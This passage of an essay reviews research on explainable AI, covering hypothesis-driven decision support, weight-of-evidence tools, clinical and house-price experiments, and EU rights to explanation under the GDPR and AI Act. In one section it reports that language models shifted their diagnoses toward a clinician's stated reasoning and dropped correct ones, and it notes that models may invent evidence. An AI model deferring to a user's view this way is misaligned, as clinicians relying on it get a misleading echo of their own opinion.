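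Even an unfaithful explanation can be useful, because it gives the user a specific claim to test. Under the principle of not taking active measures, swapping the victims should make no difference, so a single change was enough to cast doubt on it. But a plausible explanation may make people less inclined to run the test. In the loan study, everyone with access to explanations could change an applicant's details and see the AI's new decision, yet they still gave up most of their correct decisions when the AI disagreed.

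## Can a system help users build and test their own explanations?

People often stop asking questions once they have a plausible explanation, as many did after reading Theta's answers. Some researchers have therefore proposed systems that start from the user's own hypothesis and help test it. The hypothesis may be about the world, such as what is causing a patient's rash, or about the system, such as why a classifier misreads certain scans. Most experiments so far concern hypotheses about the world.

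### Evaluative AI

Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) introduces the idea with two imaginary friends, both with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind and offers evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. When Miller described the pair to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster.

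Like Bluster, most explainable AI systems pick an answer and then give reasons for it. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) call this pattern "recommend and defend" in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*. Miller objects that people fixate on the recommendation, so they either follow it too readily or dismiss it and get no further help. They also cannot choose which options to get feedback on. Contrastive explanations don't solve this. If a doctor asks why a system diagnosed melanoma rather than a harmless mole, the explanation gives the evidence against a mole but leaves out any evidence for one.

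Miller's alternative is evaluative AI, also called hypothesis-driven decision support. The tool may narrow the options but does not have to recommend one. The user picks a hypothesis, and the tool shows evidence for and against it.

In Miller's mock-up, a doctor examines a mark on a patient's back that could be any of seven conditions. The screen lists all seven, with the three most likely in bold: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer) and actinic keratosis (a patch of sun damage). When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen shows the evidence for it (the position on the back, the colour, the scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour). The doctor can then select melanoma, compare the two and decide. But the bold type is still a kind of advice, and if the true condition is not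 among the three, the doctor may never select it.

The design follows the way people explain surprising events to themselves, by thinking of a possible cause and judging how well it fits. In Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, which Miller also cites, trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that shows only supporting evidence would not help with that search.

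A doctor using Miller's evaluative AI tool tries to explain the patient's symptoms, whereas the radiologist with a heat map tries to explain the classifier's output. Miller's tool could therefore improve a diagnosis without giving the doctor a better mental model of the tool. Miller intends it for infrequent, fairly high-stakes decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made in large numbers.

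### How much each piece of evidence counts

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the idea into a working tool with a measure called weight of evidence:

woe(h : e) = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

Here h is the hypothesis and e is one piece of evidence. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Its logarithm is positive when the evidence supports the hypothesis, negative when it counts against it, and zero when it makes no difference.

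Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five marks like the patient's is a basal cell carcinoma, so the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that bleeding is six times as probable with this cancer as without it, and an asymmetric shape is half as probable. Each of these likelihood ratios, 6 and 0.5, multiplies the odds.

| What the doctor sees | Likelihood ratio | Weight | Odds so far | Probability |
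|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma selected, no evidence yet | – | – | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| "Bleeds sometimes", with a long bar marked "for" | 6 | +1.79 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| "Asymmetric shape", with a shorter bar marked "against" | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

The weights are easier to show as bars because they can be added. Adding them to the natural logarithm of the original odds gives −1.39 + 1.79 − 0.69 = −0.29, which is the logarithm of 0.75. Odds of 0.75 correspond to a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 0.43.

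The evidence as a whole triples the odds of this cancer, but the patient probably does not have it because the starting odds were low. A screen that shows only the bars leaves out those starting odds. A probability of 0.43 may still be the highest of the seven, but the doctor cannot know this without looking at the others.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. If marks that bleed also tend to scar, counting both overstates the evidence. Le and colleagues used a simple classifier that makes this assumption. They also suggest letting users discount a heavily weighted feature that they know is irrelevant, such as dense hair in a photograph of the skin.

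### Guessing house prices

Le and colleagues tested the approach on 302 people from the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person saw 12 real houses described by six features, including age, location and quality of construction, and judged how likely it was that the price was low, medium or high. One group saw the model's prediction and the weight of evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, so they didn't know which price range the evidence referred to. The third group saw no prediction either, but saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges.

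| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between people's confidence in an answer and whether it was right (1) or wrong (0). People who saw evidence for every price did significantly better than both other groups and took no longer. They followed the model's mistakes far less often than people who saw its predictions, but they also rejected somewhat more of its correct predictions.

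The improvement in accuracy was small. Someone who rated every chosen answer 50 per cent likely would score 0.25 whatever they chose, which is better than any group's average.

The model was also wrong about half of the houses, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. People who saw all the evidence agreed with wrong predictions 20.6 percentage points less often than people who saw predictions, and rejected right ones 6.6 points more often. If these differences stayed the same with a better model, showing all the evidence would lose more right answers than it gained once the model was right more than about three quarters of the time. This might happen at a lower accuracy, because people who reject a wrong prediction may still choose the wrong price.

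In a second experiment, 95 other people did the same task and explained their choices in writing. On ten of the 12 houses, people who saw evidence for every price mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups did. They also noticed when two prices had similar support. People who saw evidence for a hidden prediction mostly ignored that evidence and relied on what they knew about houses. Gajos and Mamykina had better results when they withheld the recommendation, but in their study the link from the avocado to the answer was easy to see.

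Showing evidence for every option does little to prevent mistakes when the evidence favors the wrong one. For one house, all the evidence for a medium price was positive, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Everyone chose medium, but the price was high.

### In the clinic

In *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues built EvaSKan, a tool much like Miller's mock-up. A user uploads a magnified photograph of a patch of skin and selects one of seven diagnoses. For each feature it detects, EvaSKan marks the relevant area, shows five other images with the same feature, and gives a number for how strongly the feature supports or opposes the diagnosis.

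The tool classified 140 test images about as accurately as the neural networks it is built on. With one of these networks, it scored 80.6 on a standard measure of accuracy, and the network alone scored 80.3. Le and colleagues have not reported a test with doctors. One version of the tool gives the features medical names such as "irregular streaks", but the other labels them only "Feature 1" to "Feature 8", so a doctor would first have to work out what each feature is. The researchers also trained the tool on equal numbers of all seven conditions, though some are much rarer, so a doctor would have to supply the starting odds of each condition.

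Sporsem and colleagues studied the introduction of a different tool at a Norwegian hospital over 18 months. It estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a disorder of movement, from a three-minute video. The developers had assumed that clinicians would want technical explanations of the model, but asking the clinicians what they wanted was unproductive. So the team showed three clinicians predictions for real infants, without explanations, and waited for questions.

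The second infant worried the clinicians slightly, but the model put the risk at 1 per cent. One of them, whom the study calls Hanne, asked to see what the model had detected. The developers then graphed the predicted risk for every five seconds of video. For the third infant, the risk rose near the end. The clinicians replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, but without other signs they judged it to be a coincidence.

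For the eighth infant, the model predicted a 76 per cent risk, but the clinicians thought the risk was low. "What did I miss?" Hanne wondered. She watched the video again and did another assessment of the infant's movements, and the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the infant more closely.

The graph shows clinicians where to look, but they must work out for themselves why the model found a passage risky. The study found that clinicians used and trusted the graph, but it covered only nine infants and had no comparison group, so it does not show that they made better diagnoses. The tool also gave a definite prediction, which evaluative AI is supposed to avoid. However, the hospital let clinicians see the prediction only after they had decided on further care, so they already had a view to compare with it.

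A larger experiment suggests that a definite recommendation can even work better than a choice of options. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose a combination of fluids and blood-pressure-raising drugs for each of up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Five experts had rated every possible choice in advance.

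| What the physicians saw | Made an optimal choice | Would have, by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56% | 32% |
| Two or three options to consider | 48% | 31% |
| One to three options to avoid | 43% | 43% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. Their lead over physicians with no advice or with options to consider could be due to chance. But their choices were far better than the recommendations, apparently because they used poor ones as a starting point. When the recommendation was poor, they chose a treatment neighbouring it in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 26 per cent for unaided physicians. Neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be optimal than ones further away.

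Of the seven physicians who wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, five had seen a single recommendation. Several who saw options to consider complained of confusion, and 23 who saw options to avoid wanted to know what to do instead. The system chose the options in every format, so this was not a full test of evaluative AI. But the responses count against the assumption that people always reason better when a system withholds its recommendation. A definite answer that conflicts with a physician's view can trigger further thought, as it did for Hanne.

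### The cost of thinking harder

Miller concedes that evaluative AI will probably demand more effort than a recommendation, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. In the house-price experiment, the extra evidence did not slow people down, but *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, a later study that Miller co-wrote, found that it did when the task was to spot themes in sets of words. People who explored evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than people who saw only a recommendation, and they took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9.

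The study did find a difference in how readily people said yes, measured as

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes a person finds, F is the share of false themes the person accepts, and Z converts each share to a position on a bell curve. A c of zero means the person leans toward neither yes nor no, and a higher value means the person demands more evidence before saying yes. For people without AI, c was about 1.16. It was 0.19 lower among people who saw recommendations and 0.34 lower when the recommendations came with explanations. People who explored evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from people without AI.

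The researchers call the drop a "hidden bias", citing the example of an investigator who becomes too quick to identify a suspect. But people without AI were already very reluctant to say yes, so recommendations moved those who received them closer to neutral. Whether this is harmful depends on whether false accusations are worse than missed suspects. The drop also appeared among people who had both a recommendation and a way to explore alternatives, so the exploration tools did not cancel the recommendation's influence.

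A simpler way to make people think is to delay the system's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but it failed to recognize the key ingredient in a quarter of the meals. The cognitive forcing designs made people decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

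When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion straight away replaced the ingredient it chose 64 per cent of the time, while people with a forcing design did so 48 per cent of the time. The share who found the right ingredient was 8 per cent without a forcing design and 27 per cent with one. Among people who saw no AI suggestions for the same meals, it was 49 per cent, so the forcing designs prevented less than half of the loss in accuracy. Across all the meals, people with forcing designs did no better than people who saw suggestions straight away. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not evidence that making people commit to an answer first works better than the other two. Gajos and Mamykina later found that committing first did not help people learn.

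People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and the benefits were uneven. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 per cent among people who enjoy mental effort. Among the rest, the share rose only from 3 to 6 per cent, a rise that could be due to chance. But both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient.

Designers may be able to reduce the effort instead of forcing people to make it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked factual claims with help from an AI and could open the source documents beside its verdict. About two thirds opened every document, and almost everyone opened at least one for each claim. By contrast, most people who used Theta never followed a link. The researchers suggest that people opened more documents because they did not have to leave the page. When the evidence was available, people judged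 the AI's verdicts successfully with every kind of explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that people relied less on the AI and felt more confident when they used the evidence.

### Finding out where a system fails

Users who want to explain the system itself need different help. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, rank explanations by how much they support a user's own effort to understand an AI system. For the classifier that reads chest scans, the seven levels of their Explanation Scorecard might look like this:

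| Level | What the radiologist gets |
|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | A heat map of the part of the scan that mattered |
| 2. Successes | Scans that the classifier labelled correctly |
| 3. Failures | Scans that it labelled wrongly |
| 4. AI reasoning | The rules by which it decides |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | The reasons why it got those scans wrong |
| 6. Exploration | A way to change a scan and see whether the label changes |
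| 7. Interactive adaptation | A way to give feedback that improves the classifier and its explanations |

A user who sees only the classifier's successes may trust it too much, but failures can disprove a hypothesis about how it works. If the radiologist suspects that the classifier looks for dense spots, a dense spot that it missed shows that the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

Three of the researchers scored 34 systems from the 2019 to 2021 literature. Levels 1 and 6 were the most common among the larger groups of systems, two systems reached Level 7, and none received a final score of 5. A heat map gives the user little to reason with, while an exploration tool leaves the user to decide what to try. Few systems connected the two by giving a reason why the classifier fails on certain scans.

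The Scorecard is a useful checklist, but there is little evidence that its order is right. The first two raters agreed on only about half of the scores, and the group then revised the definitions until everyone agreed. Mueller and colleagues describe an earlier version that put diagnosis of failures at the top and had no level for adaptation. Neither paper tests whether users understand a system better when it scores at a higher level. Hoffman and colleagues found that only 11 of the 165 reports they started with described experiments with people.

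Tutorials could supply some of the missing information about failures. Mueller and Klein proposed in 2011 that people learn about intelligent software by experiencing its successes and failures, especially near the limits of what it can do. In a tutorial, the radiologist might go through 20 scans, predicting the classifier's label for each one and then seeing the label the classifier gave. Mueller and colleagues recommend this approach but give no figures for how much it helps. Designers would have to choose the cases carefully, because people who explain a set of errors tend to find one broad rule and overlook the exceptions. A tutorial can also become misleading when developers update the classifier.

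Users can also look for the limits themselves. Researchers try to fool neural networks with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, so that the network gets them wrong. *Explaining Explanation, Part 4* (Hoffman, Miller and colleagues, 2018) suggests that users make such alterations to answer their own contrastive questions. If the radiologist wants to know why the classifier said "cancer" and not "scar tissue", they can blur the edge of the spot, then remove the scanner's mark in the corner, and see which change alters the label.

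Altering a scan and observing how the classifier responds tests the classifier directly. But the altered scan may look unlike any the classifier would receive in practice, in which case the response may reveal little about real patients. The user also has to think of the right change.

### Questions instead of answers

Prudence begins with a question, and some older programs worked similarly. Mueller and colleagues cite proposals from 1989 and 1995 for critiquing systems, which comment on a plan the user proposes, for instance by comparing its risks with those of an alternative. They see this as a sort of Socratic dialogue that encourages users to explain their plans to themselves. They also cite research in which critiquing improved people's planning and forecasting, though improving a plan is different from understanding an AI system.

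Tutors who only asked questions did as well as other tutors, and a fixed routine of questions helped people find bugs in a game-playing agent. The questions need not be clever, since the routine repeated the same few. But in both cases people could check their answers against a text or recorded games. A system that asked a doctor "What else could this be?" without offering evidence would leave a wrong answer uncorrected.

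### When the evidence follows the user

Letting people choose the hypotheses risks confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. A doctor who suspects basal cell carcinoma can select it in EvaSKan, read the evidence in favour and stop. Showing evidence against each hypothesis helps only if the doctor reads it and takes it seriously, and people are good at explaining away contradictions. A designer could require users to open at least one rival hypothesis, but that would reduce the control that Miller wants them to have.

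The risk grows if a language model supplies the evidence, because the model may also lean towards the user's hypothesis. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 configurations of eight language models 61 published medical cases and asked for lists of possible diagnoses, first with the case alone and then with a clinician's reasoning added. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis, but when the clinician's reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the share of lists that included it fell by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

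Good reasoning from the clinician raised the share by 20.4 points, partly because the models repeated the correct diagnosis they had just been given. Either way, a clinician who takes the model's agreement as independent support is counting the same opinion twice. The effect is partly avoidable, since the three models in that test recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading reasoning when the prompt made clear that the clinician was uncertain. Lopez and colleagues did not ask the models for evidence for and against a hypothesis, but a tool that did so would also have to give the model the user's thinking.

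In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) count only a handful of attempts to build evaluative AI, one of which uses a language model to write the evidence in conversation. Because such a model may invent evidence, they propose letting users contest it. The tool would present its reasoning as a network of arguments, in which symptoms support or oppose diagnoses, and diagnoses support or oppose treatments. A doctor who disagreed could change the weight of a symptom or add an argument and see the result. In their example, antiviral drugs and antibiotics each have a strength of 0.40, and a drug that opens the airways has a strength of 0.31.

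Unlike the simple sum of weights, the network can represent links between pieces of evidence. But its output is a ranking of the options. People may treat the top option as a recommendation, although Yin and colleagues say the ranking is not a decision. They have not tested the design on users.

Weights of evidence are less likely to be made up than a language model's prose. In the tools that Le and colleagues built, the weights are part of the calculation the model would use to classify the case, so they are faithful to that part of the model. They can still be wrong about the world, as the misleading evidence for the medium-priced house showed. A doctor can check whether a mark bleeds by looking at it or asking the patient, but cannot check in the same way whether bleeding is six times as probable with basal cell carcinoma as without it.

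## Is it a fault if a system does not explain the way people do?

Tools that help users build their own explanations take effort to use, and their benefits so far are modest, so a defender of the premise can ask why a machine-generated explanation should resemble a human one. A railway timetable is nothing like what one person would tell another about getting to work, but passengers can use it to catch their trains.

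### Persuading without informing

The way people explain things is in some ways a poor model for a system to copy. People settle for a plausible story, as the captain of the Vincennes did before shooting down an airliner, and they often prefer a simple cause to a probable one. In *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*, Hoffman and colleagues remark that some people believe an explanation is good even when its reasoning has flaws or gaps. A developer who wanted to satisfy these people would build a system that tells short, smooth causal stories. Language models can already write such stories, whether their answers are right or wrong. Perhaps a system should report what it computed, even if users find the report dry and unnatural.

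This is a good argument against imitating the stories people like. But people make up their own stories when a system does not provide one. Users compare a heat map with the explanation they would have given, and readers of an accurate chart draw conclusions that it does not support. People will probably judge a dry report by its plausibility too.

When people explain things, they sometimes also notice gaps and look for contrary evidence, and a system can support that part of the process without flattering anyone. Hoffman and colleagues want explanations to help people notice apparent inconsistencies, and they think it can be useful for users to see a system fail or reach its limits. Designing a system this way would often make its output less persuasive. The danger of persuasion is therefore a reason to be careful about which parts of human explaining a system supports, but not a reason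 to avoid supporting the search for errors.

### An explanation as raw material

People who are given an explanation can still build their own. Chi's students explained sentences that someone else had written, and a radiologist could use a heat map the same way. Hoffman and colleagues come close to accepting this. Their "Golden Rule" is to explain things to others in a way that helps them explain to themselves. Their revised diagram of the process keeps the explanatory material but adds a loop in which users refine their mental models as they work. They also allow that the measurements from the 2018 diagram could carry over to the new one.

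If the two models are compatible, the premise may only leave out a step, but adding that step changes what counts as a good explanation. Raw material should leave the user something to work out, whereas a finished explanation should leave as little as possible. A label of "cancer" with a heat map looks finished. Showing five scans that the classifier misread, each with its heat map, could prompt the radiologist to look for a pattern. The Meal Assistant's users learned more from a fact when they had to draw the conclusion themselves, and Theta's readers lost interest in asking questions once they had an explanation. A display designed to settle a question may therefore do little to help the user think about it.

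According to Hoffman and colleagues, the 2018 diagram was based on the assumption that users would learn how the system works at the start, during instruction on the task. They list 14 questions that can make a user want an explanation, and many of these arise later, such as "What do I do if it gets it wrong?" A system that keeps learning may also need explaining again after it changes. Most machine-generated explanations address a particular output, but only about three of the 14 questions concern one. Some of the others, such as "How do I use it?", have plain answers that nobody needs to discover.

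### Who wants an explanation?

In *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) asked 18 professionals what they wanted to know about the AI systems in their work. The 16 men and two women all had postgraduate degrees and had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. Several had worked with military command and control systems. The interviews averaged 23 minutes.

The researchers expected all participants to want explanations, and better ones than they usually got. But only about half were interested in explanations at all, and only three explicitly said they wanted explanations of how the AI works. One participant had never fully understood a system but had worked with it "enough to trust it".

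Others wanted a lot of explanation, and eleven said that they, or people in other roles, sometimes needed to examine the technical details. One participant, who had to pass results on to commanders, disliked using anything they could not explain. This person changed a tool's inputs to see what affected its answer, compared the answer with their own analysis, and did not use the tool if it still made no sense. The participant had learned most from sitting beside developers and watching a stranger's YouTube videos.

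The researchers combined the answers into a "playbook" for developers. Some of its entries are:

| Role | What people in this role want to know | What else they want |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | The system's biases, assumptions and limits | Enough understanding to explain it to clients |
| Buyers | Whether the training data suit the conditions of use | Vendors who do not "dumb things down" |
| Developers | When more data stop being worth the cost | A chance to change inputs and see the outputs |
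| Evaluators | How inputs relate to outputs | Access to developers when the system does something bizarre |
| Trainers | How the system behaves near its limits | A large collection of such cases |
| End users | How the system works and why it gave a particular output | A chance to "poke around" |

These interviews partly support the view that many people have no use for an inquiry. But the people who did not want to investigate did not ask for a heat map either. Some relied on experience, or on engineers and vendors they trusted. More than half of the participants wanted to know about the data that go into a system, which few machine-generated explanations describe. When participants said they wanted to understand something, they usually meant how a system works in general, not why it gave a particular output.

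The evidence has clear limits. Several of the researchers were already critics of the premise, and they sorted the answers into themes by their own judgement. The consent form told participants that people sometimes call AI systems "black boxes", which may have influenced their answers. What people say they want may differ from what would help them. The sample included no clinicians and nobody whom a system had refused a loan or a job, so the interviews provide little evidence about the people who may most need a plain statement.

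### Applicants, auditors and developers

Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Michael Hind and others say that people affected by a decision need to know whether it was fair, while developers need to know whether the system is working and how to improve it. IBM built a demonstration with separate displays for a bank's customers, loan officers and data scientists. Hoffman and colleagues consider much of this matching of explanations to groups speculative, but the groups clearly have different purposes.

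The premise that systems can generate and present explanations is probably strongest when people need recourse, a way to get a different result by changing something. For example, a bank might refuse a loan and write that it would have approved the application if the applicant had owed €2,000 less. The applicant can use this without a mental model of the system or an account of what caused the refusal. The statement only has to be true of the system, the change has to be possible, and the bank has to keep the same rule until the applicant tries again. Discovering the same fact by exploring the system at length would be slower and no more useful.

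The same applicant might instead suspect that the bank has confused their records with someone else's. The sentence about debt would then be little help, because it is based on the data the applicant doubts. To challenge the decision, the applicant has to see the data and check whether they are correct, which is an inquiry, even if a brief one.

Auditors and developers need more than a system's statements because their job is to investigate. If a lender's system gives low income as the reason for every refusal, an auditor should treat that explanation as part of the evidence and test it by rerunning the system with higher incomes.

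A developer looking for a bug wants the cause of a surprising output, like the woman with water on her kitchen floor. The developers in the playbook wanted to change inputs for the same reason. For debugging, a faithful explanation matters more than a readable one. A developer can use a printout of every step even if it is hard to read, but a readable summary that omits the faulty step could waste a whole day.

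A clinician with no time may need only a recommendation, without an explanation. If the clinician does look at an explanation, checking it has to be quicker than thinking through the case, just as checking the highlighted paths was quicker than solving the largest mazes.

### A refused phone contract

European data protection law treats an explanation as something one party owes another. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of credit online.

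The leading judgment on this right is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which tells national courts how to interpret EU law. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment had found her credit too poor.

Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the company that made the assessment, gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain facts about her equally. According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, this information suggested that her credit was very good, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal. The explanation she received therefore apparently did not describe the calculation behind the refusal.

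In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that the company owed CK more information. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, even though it had provided nothing further. CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. This included her data, the mathematical formula, and the value the company had assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted her to have the scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the company's answer.

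The CJEU took a different approach in February 2025. It held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how they led to the result. The company cannot avoid this by arguing that the calculation is complicated. The court also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. For an assessment like hers, the national court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, meaning a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

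The word "actually" makes faithfulness part of the legal duty, but CK still has no easy way to tell whether a new explanation is faithful. If the company believes the relevant information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to a supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see. The law therefore relies partly on authorities and courts to check what the recipient cannot check alone.

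The CJEU held that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly unless they can understand the reasons. But the company's duty concerns the content and form of what it provides. The judgment does not require the company to test whether CK has understood, so a company could presumably meet the standard with a clear explanation that some readers misunderstood.

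That possibility is realistic, because many people misread the counterfactual explanations in Xuan and colleagues' experiment. The CJEU also had contesting decisions in mind, but a counterfactual is better suited to recourse. If the problem is a mistake in CK's personal data, her separate right to see the data may help her more. The law lets people ask again when an explanation fails, but CK waited more than five years between the Austrian ruling and the CJEU's judgment.

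### Article 86 and the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to explanation. Article 86, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in employment, education and essential services. If such a decision significantly affects a person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

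Unlike the GDPR rule, Article 86 can apply when a human makes the final decision. According to the text on Springlex, it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, according to the Act's statement of purpose, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171*. The European consumer organization BEUC, which campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let consumers challenge decisions effectively.

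A bank could satisfy much of Article 86 by having an employee write to an applicant that its system had rated them as high risk, and that a loan officer had refused the application because of this rating and a recent job loss. Both rights place the duty to explain on an organization, and neither requires the AI system to generate the explanation. They support the idea that one party can give another an explanation, but not the idea that a system can explain itself.

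Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is less clear when anyone will be able to use the right it gives. The AI Act became generally applicable on that date, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for the high-risk systems in question to 2 December 2027. These rules, in the first three sections of Chapter III, define high-risk systems and set out the duties of those who make and use them. The Omnibus did not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*.

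Article 86 may have little or no effect in practice before December 2027. Another provision that the Omnibus amended covers high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start. The Act applies to their operators only if the systems' design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this excludes every high-risk system in use today, at least for now. An unchanged credit-scoring system could remain outside Article 86 even after 2027, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A court might reject this reading because it leaves almost nobody bound by a right that is in force.

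Two national courts have asked the CJEU about Article 86. One asked whether a consumer can demand an explanation or the algorithm itself, according to Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). The other asked whether it is enough that an expert has verified the AI's result using professional skill and experience, according to the text reproduced by EU Law Radar. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) argued in May that neither case could yet succeed under Article 86.

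If expert verification were enough, the person would receive an assurance instead of reasons. Some of the professionals Hoffman and colleagues interviewed were content to rely on engineers they trusted. But professionals may be able to choose whom to trust, and can sometimes stop using a system that disappoints them, while a refused applicant can do neither. An assurance also gives the applicant no reasons to dispute. An expert's check could still protect them from a mistake, so it may be a useful safeguard even if it is a poor explanation.

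### From mismatch to failure

Systems that present finished explanations do not work the way people do when they explain a surprising event. This difference becomes a practical failure only if it stops someone from doing what they need the explanation for, such as reversing a refusal or finding a bug. The railway timetable differs in this way, but people can still use it for what they need. The first explanation CK received did fail, but mainly because it apparently described the wrong calculation. Discussing the same false information with the company for an hour would not have helped her.

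A critic who blames a failure on the mismatch between how systems and people explain has to specify what the recipient needs to do and show that a faithful, clearly written explanation does not enable them to do it. The critic also has to show that people do better when they can question and test the same system, and that the improvement justifies the extra time. Without that comparison, the critic cannot rule out that the task is too hard for anyone who lacks the necessary knowledge.

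The house-price experiment comes fairly close to testing this, because people made better judgements when they could see the evidence for every price. But they were trying to explain house prices and had no decision of their own to contest. A more direct test could give three groups of people a refused loan application. One group would be told only that it was refused, another would also receive a letter stating a change that would have reversed the refusal, and the third could alter the application and rerun the system. Some of the applications would contain an error planted in the applicant's records.

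The researchers would then count how many people in each group found a change that led to approval and how many found the error. If the letter worked as well as the tool for both purposes, the mismatch would be harmless in this setting. If the letter was enough to win approval but many more people found the error with the tool, the mismatch would be a fault for people who want to contest a decision, but not for those who only want to know what to change.
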